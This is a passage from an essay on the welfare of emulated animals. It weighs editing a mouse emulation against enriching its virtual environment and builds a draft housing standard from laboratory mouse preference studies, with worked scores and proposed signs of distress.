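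In practice, it is hard to know what to change. The mink in plain cages hurried to investigate everything, and if boredom helps drive exploration, a mouse without it might explore and learn less. In *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, Sloat quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's prediction that experiments with altered emulations would probably leave most of them cognitively impaired or mentally ill.

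An edit could also remove the signs of distress without removing the distress. The essay on emulation as an anchor argues that if an emulation with no preferences at all were made to suffer, its suffering would still be bad. Similarly, a bear that no longer wanted to roam could still be frightened or in pain.

Even an edit that worked might leave the animal with a poorer life. A mouse that could not be bored might not enjoy new things either. It may then have lost a good deal, unless welfare is only the absence of bad feelings. The University of Essex's *We might one day create virtual worlds* (2022) goes further and argues that removing a being's free will amounts to destroying the being it was. That argument is about characters capable of moral reflection, so it hardly applies to a mouse's boredom. Also, if the operator made the edit before first running the emulation, there would be no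 earlier emulated mouse to destroy.

The clearest drawback of editing an emulation is the loss of fidelity, because its behaviour no longer has the same internal causes as the original's. A laboratory that tested an anxiety drug on emulated mice that could not feel fear would learn little about anxiety. The same edit might not matter in a short study of how the retina responds to edges, but the laboratory would have to check that against unedited emulations or real mice. The more an operator edits an emulated mouse, the less the operator can learn from research on real mice about what it still needs.

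For most needs, then, editing is a poor substitute for a better environment. A virtual nest is easy to provide, and if it is the wrong kind, the mouse's behaviour can still show that. Editing makes more sense when an experiment cannot avoid causing brief harm, as painkillers do in a real laboratory.

Company is the hardest case. Mice are social, and an operator with only one emulated mouse might have to run a second emulation to give it a real companion, and the second mouse would need care too. Reducing the first mouse's need for company might be kinder, but nobody knows how to do that.

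## A worked example: minimum conditions for an emulated mouse

Suppose the operator improves the emulated mouse's environment rather than altering the mouse. Research on mice is detailed enough to suggest what that environment should contain, but this is only a worked example, because nobody has built a faithful emulation of a mouse and there is no standard for housing one.

### The imagined mouse

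Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, wrote in December 2025 that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems hopes to emulate a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, within two years.

IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026) reports that Exin, a San Francisco start-up, connected an AI model to a living mouse for three nights. The AI chose what to show the mouse on four screens, predicted its response, compared the prediction with the mouse's brain signals and movements, and corrected its model. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night alone. The resulting "digital twin" predicts one mouse's responses, but the report doesn't suggest that it copies the circuits behind them, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

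The example is a faithful emulation of an adult female mouse weighing about 25 g, and it may have a mind. Its neural connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear with experience, which Zanichelli and colleagues require even of a "minimal brain emulation". Its simulated body can be cold, hungry or tired, and the emulation runs at normal speed.

### What mice choose and what they work for

Some of the best evidence supports providing nesting material. *Strength of preference for nesting material as environmental enrichment for laboratory mice* (Van de Weerd, van Loo and van Zutphen, 1998) reports that 47 mice, given a choice between a cage with paper tissues or towels and a cage with a hard nest box, spent over 69 per cent of their time with the paper and under 25 per cent with the box. When the researchers put the tissues on a wire grid, which mice usually avoid, and the box on comfortable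 sawdust, 24 females still spent over 67 per cent of their time with the tissues.

The most important property of nesting material seems to be that a mouse can build with it. *Preferences for nesting material as environmental enrichment for laboratory mice* (1997) suggested that the material's structure mattered more than whether it was paper or wood. A virtual paper tissue that looked right but would not tear or hold its shape would therefore be of little use.

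Gaskill, Gordon and colleagues (2012), in *Heat or Insulation*, estimated how much nesting material mice need. They gave groups of three mice a cage at 20°C with up to 10 g of material, connected to another cage at between 20 and 35°C. The mice generally preferred 26 to 29°C, but between 6 and 10 g of material they shifted from seeking warmth to building a nest. Gaskill and colleagues recommend at least 6 g at normal laboratory temperatures and say mice may need up to 10 g.

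Mice are also particular about shelters. *Assessment of the use of two commercially available environmental enrichments* (Van Loo, Blom and Meijer, 2005) compared a 20 g paper box with a 95 g plastic one. The mice pushed the paper box around, gnawed extra holes in it and slept inside it. They never slept in the plastic box, which was too heavy for them to move. The boxes also differed in shape and material, so the experiment does not show that weight made the difference.

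A ready-made burrow may not be enough either. Sherwin, Haug and colleagues (2004), in *Studies on the motivation for burrowing by laboratory mice*, let eight mice dig in two compartments of peat, then destroyed the burrows in one. The mice dug as much where their burrows were intact as where they had lost them, so they seem to want to dig as well as to have a burrow.

To find out how much mice value something, researchers make it harder to reach. In *Laboratory mice persist in gaining access to resources* (Sherwin, 1996), mice had to cross shallow water to leave a cage that had everything they needed to survive. They still crossed several times a day to reach shelter, another mouse, extra space, a running wheel, toys or deep sawdust. As the crossings became longer, the mice kept up these visits about as persistently as visits to food.

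Mice will also work to reach places that contain nothing, which makes that result less decisive. In *The motivation of group-housed laboratory mice to leave an enriched laboratory cage* (Sherwin, 2007), mice had companions, a nest, a wheel and things to chew, but one mouse in each of six groups kept pressing a switch to get into a small empty cage. It did so however many presses were required, though the demand curve suggested that the empty cage was not especially important to it. Sherwin thinks the mice were patrolling or gathering information. Some of the water crossings may have had the same purpose, so they are better evidence that mice want somewhere else to go than that they want each particular item.

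*Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice* (Hobbiesiefken, Urmersbach and colleagues, 2023) supports including company among the minimum conditions. Twelve female mice, housed in groups of four, could move freely between two cages. Any two cage mates were in the same cage about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had moved independently and divided their time equally between the cages. The mice differed in their preferences for many of the enrichment items, which is a reason to provide several kinds.

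Wild mice can help show whether a laboratory behaviour is a product of the cage. Meijer and Robbers (2014), in *Wheel running in the wild*, put running wheels in a city green space and in sand dunes. Over the first two years in the city, they recorded 734 runs by mice. When they stopped supplying food there, fewer animals came, but a larger share of the visits included wheel running. It would therefore be reasonable to add a wheel to an emulated mouse's environment, although most of the wild runners were young.

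### An empty box, a diorama and a burrow

The **empty box** has a smooth floor of 330 square centimetres, the EU minimum for a mouse cage. It stays at 20°C and always has food and water. The mouse lives alone.

The **diorama** is the same box with 40 pieces of beautiful scenery in and around it, including ferns, mossy stones, a tree stump with a small door, and another mouse that washes its face every few minutes. Clouds pass and birds sing, but the ferns do not bend, the door does not open, and the other mouse is a recording. The operator replaces ten pieces every week.

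The **burrow** is plainer. It has a nest area the same size as the box and an outer area of 1,600 square centimetres, and the mouse can move between them at any time. Besides food and water, it contains six kinds of thing: tissues, a light paper shelter, soil firm enough to hold a tunnel, hidden seeds, a second emulated mouse, and the outer area itself. The operator makes three changes to the outer area every week.

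The *richness* score is the number of kinds of thing the mouse can use. The empty box scores 0 and the burrow 6. The diorama scores 1, because the mouse can stand behind one of the stones.

*Novelty* is the number of changes each week that the mouse treats as new, judged by whether it explores them more than familiar things. Suppose it treats four of the ten new pieces of scenery in the diorama as new, and all three changes in the burrow. The scores are 0 for the box, 4 for the diorama and 3 for the burrow.

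*Control* uses the average described earlier, with six equally weighted outcomes and each chance measured over an hour. The burrow figures are invented but plausible.

| Outcome | Burrow: chance if it tries | Burrow: chance if it doesn't | Burrow: contingency | Diorama: contingency | Box: contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being warm | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Being hidden | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
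| Making a tunnel | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding a seed | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Having company | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Visiting another area | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The contingencies add up to 5.0 for the burrow, 0.2 for the diorama and 0.1 for the box. Dividing by six gives 0.83, 0.03 and 0.02.

| World | Things a visitor would count | Richness | Novelty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
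| Empty box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Diorama | 40 | 1 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Burrow | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.83 |

The diorama offers the most novelty of the three environments, and a visitor would probably think it the richest, but it gives the mouse almost no more control than the empty box does. This result depends little on the invented numbers, because the diorama's doors are painted on and the mouse cannot open them.

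The calculation leaves out eating and drinking, which the mouse controls fully in every world. Including them would raise the scores to 0.88 for the burrow, 0.28 for the diorama and 0.26 for the box, so the diorama would still score barely higher than the box. Equal weights are also a simplification. The water-crossing experiment found no significant differences between the resources tested, but that does not show that mice value them equally.

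### A draft standard

The draft conditions below are for one emulated female mouse and her companion. A requirement is marked "supported" if mice in experiments chose or worked for what it provides, and "extrapolated" if it goes beyond what those experiments tested or relies on evidence from other species. Applying any of these requirements to an emulation is a further inference.

| Requirement | Basis |
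|---|---|
| At least 10 g of nesting material that the mice can carry, shred and shape | Supported |
| A choice of temperatures from 20 to 30°C | Supported |
| A shelter that the mice can enter, move and gnaw | Supported |
| Ground that the mice can dig and that holds a tunnel | Supported |
| A compatible companion | Supported |
| A place where each mouse can get away from the other | Extrapolated |
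| Food always available, with some extra food hidden | Extrapolated |
| An outer area of at least 1,600 square centimetres, always open | Access supported; size a guess |
| At least one noticeable change a week, in the mice's own time, and only in the outer area | Extrapolated; rate a guess |
| Matching signals about movement from the eyes, inner ears and limbs | Extrapolated |
| No reset that undoes what the mice have built | Guess |

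The virtual environment should meet all of these requirements. One with only the nesting material and shelter would resemble the modestly enriched cages in Bailoo's study, where mice performed about as much stereotypic behaviour as mice on bare bedding.

Some of these conditions are easier to meet in software than in a laboratory. Gaskill and colleagues consider it impractical to provide several temperatures within an ordinary cage, but a programmer can make one end of a virtual burrow warmer. A companion is much harder to provide because it may have to be a second emulated mouse. Nobody knows whether a simpler program could keep a mouse company.

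The 1,600 square centimetres is the least secure number. In *Behavioural demand functions of caged laboratory mice for additional space*, Sherwin and Nicol (1997) made mice operate a switch between 5 and 80 times to enter an extra area. The slope of the demand curve was −0.347. On the logarithmic scales normally used for such curves, this means that raising the requirement sixteenfold, from 5 operations to 80, cuts access to 16^(−0.347), or about 38 per cent of its original level. The mice would then be doing about six times as much work in total (16 × 0.38), so they evidently wanted to get in.

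But the mice responded almost equally to areas of 196 and 1,600 square centimetres. Sherwin and Nicol suggest that the mice may have been trying to escape, looking for something they lacked, or finding all the areas about equally rewarding. The experiment supports giving a mouse somewhere else to go, but it does not show how large that place should be. I chose the largest area tested for convenience, because extra virtual space takes little computing power.

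### How failure would show

An operator who met every line of the standard could still have a miserable mouse, so the standard needs some signs of failure.

Repetitive loops are the most obvious behaviour to monitor. In their earlier experiment on stereotypic behaviour, Hobbiesiefken and colleagues counted a mouse as tracing a route after at least three identical laps, and as bar-chewing after three seconds or three bouts in a row. Software could apply the same rules all day. It should not automatically count wheel running as stereotypic, since free-living mice choose to do it, but it should flag a mouse that does little else.

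Prolonged inactivity is easier to miss. In the same experiment, mice in conventional cages were inactive more often than mice in enriched cages during the night, when mice are normally busy. The observers scored any motionless mouse as inactive, whether it was asleep or awake. An operator could tell sleep from wakefulness by the emulated brain's activity, and should worry more about a mouse that lies awake for hours than one that is asleep.

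The third sign is indiscriminate interest. The operator could occasionally present a seed, a plain block and a puff of air. A mouse that hurried to investigate all three might be bored, although the best evidence for this sign comes from mink.

Mice with well-furnished cages sometimes leave them for empty spaces, so leaving the burrow for an empty room would not be a sign of failure. Staying in the empty room would be more worrying.

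If an emulated mouse showed no signs of trouble after weeks in the empty box, that would be poor evidence that the box was adequate. Some real mice in barren cages show few signs, and the emulation might have failed to copy whatever makes other mice pace.

### Replaying a life to a copy

A yoked animal never matches its partner perfectly, because it has a different brain and a different history. An emulation would allow a far closer match:

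1. Save the mouse's state, let it spend an hour in the burrow, and record every signal that reaches its brain from its simulated body and surroundings.
2. Start a copy from the saved state and play it the recording. Discard every command that the copy's brain sends to its muscles.
3. Give both mice the same new problem, such as finding the way out of a cold draught, and compare how they do.

Both mice would start with the same brain and the same past, and they would receive identical sensations. The operator would treat them differently only by letting one of them influence what happened, so in that sense the test would isolate control.

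However, this experiment cannot detect an effect of control if the emulation contains no randomness. A copy that starts in the same state and receives the same signals will then make the same decisions, so whenever it decides to turn left, the recording will also turn left. A different decision would not change the recording, but the copy never makes one and so cannot discover that it lacks control. The two brains would end the hour in identical states, regardless of how much control matters to mice.

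Random noise in the simulated neurons would break the match between the copy's decisions and the original's. If their decisions had a 1 per cent chance of differing each second, the chance that they had agreed throughout would be 0.99^60, or about 55 per cent, after a minute, and 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, after five minutes. The operator would also need copies that had new noise but kept their control, because noise alone could make two mice behave differently later.

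Once its decisions differed from the recording, the copy would feel its body keep running when it tried to stop. It would have even less control than the yoked dogs, which could at least move their heads. Even a recording of a pleasant hour might become frightening, and one that included pain would be worse. If losing control harms mice, the test could reveal that harm only by causing it, and deleting the copy afterwards would not undo what it had felt.

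A milder version would replay only outside events, such as the arrival of seeds or changes in temperature, and leave the copy in control of its body. The copy could look and walk where it liked, so its sensations would no longer match the original's exactly, and the yoked experiment would be unusually good but not perfect. It would also be more relevant to a housing standard, because an operator is much more likely to put food on a timer than to control a mouse's movements. I would choose this version, with harmless events and a rule for stopping at the first signs of distress.

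### If the mouse were a wolf

For an emulated wolf, the requirements for matching movement signals and for not undoing what the animal has built could stay the same. Several den sites would replace the tissues and the paper shelter, and the temperatures would need to suit a wolf.

The line on space would change most, because wolves are itinerant. Their ratio of daily travel to range size is 0.08, so a wolf would need about 12.5 days (1 ÷ 0.08) of ordinary travel to walk once around its range. The standard might therefore require several distinct regions, as for the polar bear, spread over roughly the distance a wolf travels in that time. Moving would give the wolf much of its novelty, so the weekly change could matter less.

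Most of the marks in the second column would also get worse. The evidence about roaming comes from comparisons between species, not from experiments that tested how hard wolves would work for more space, so the line on space would be extrapolated at best, and the amount of space would still be a guess. The wolf would also need a pack, so the operator would have several more wolves to look after.
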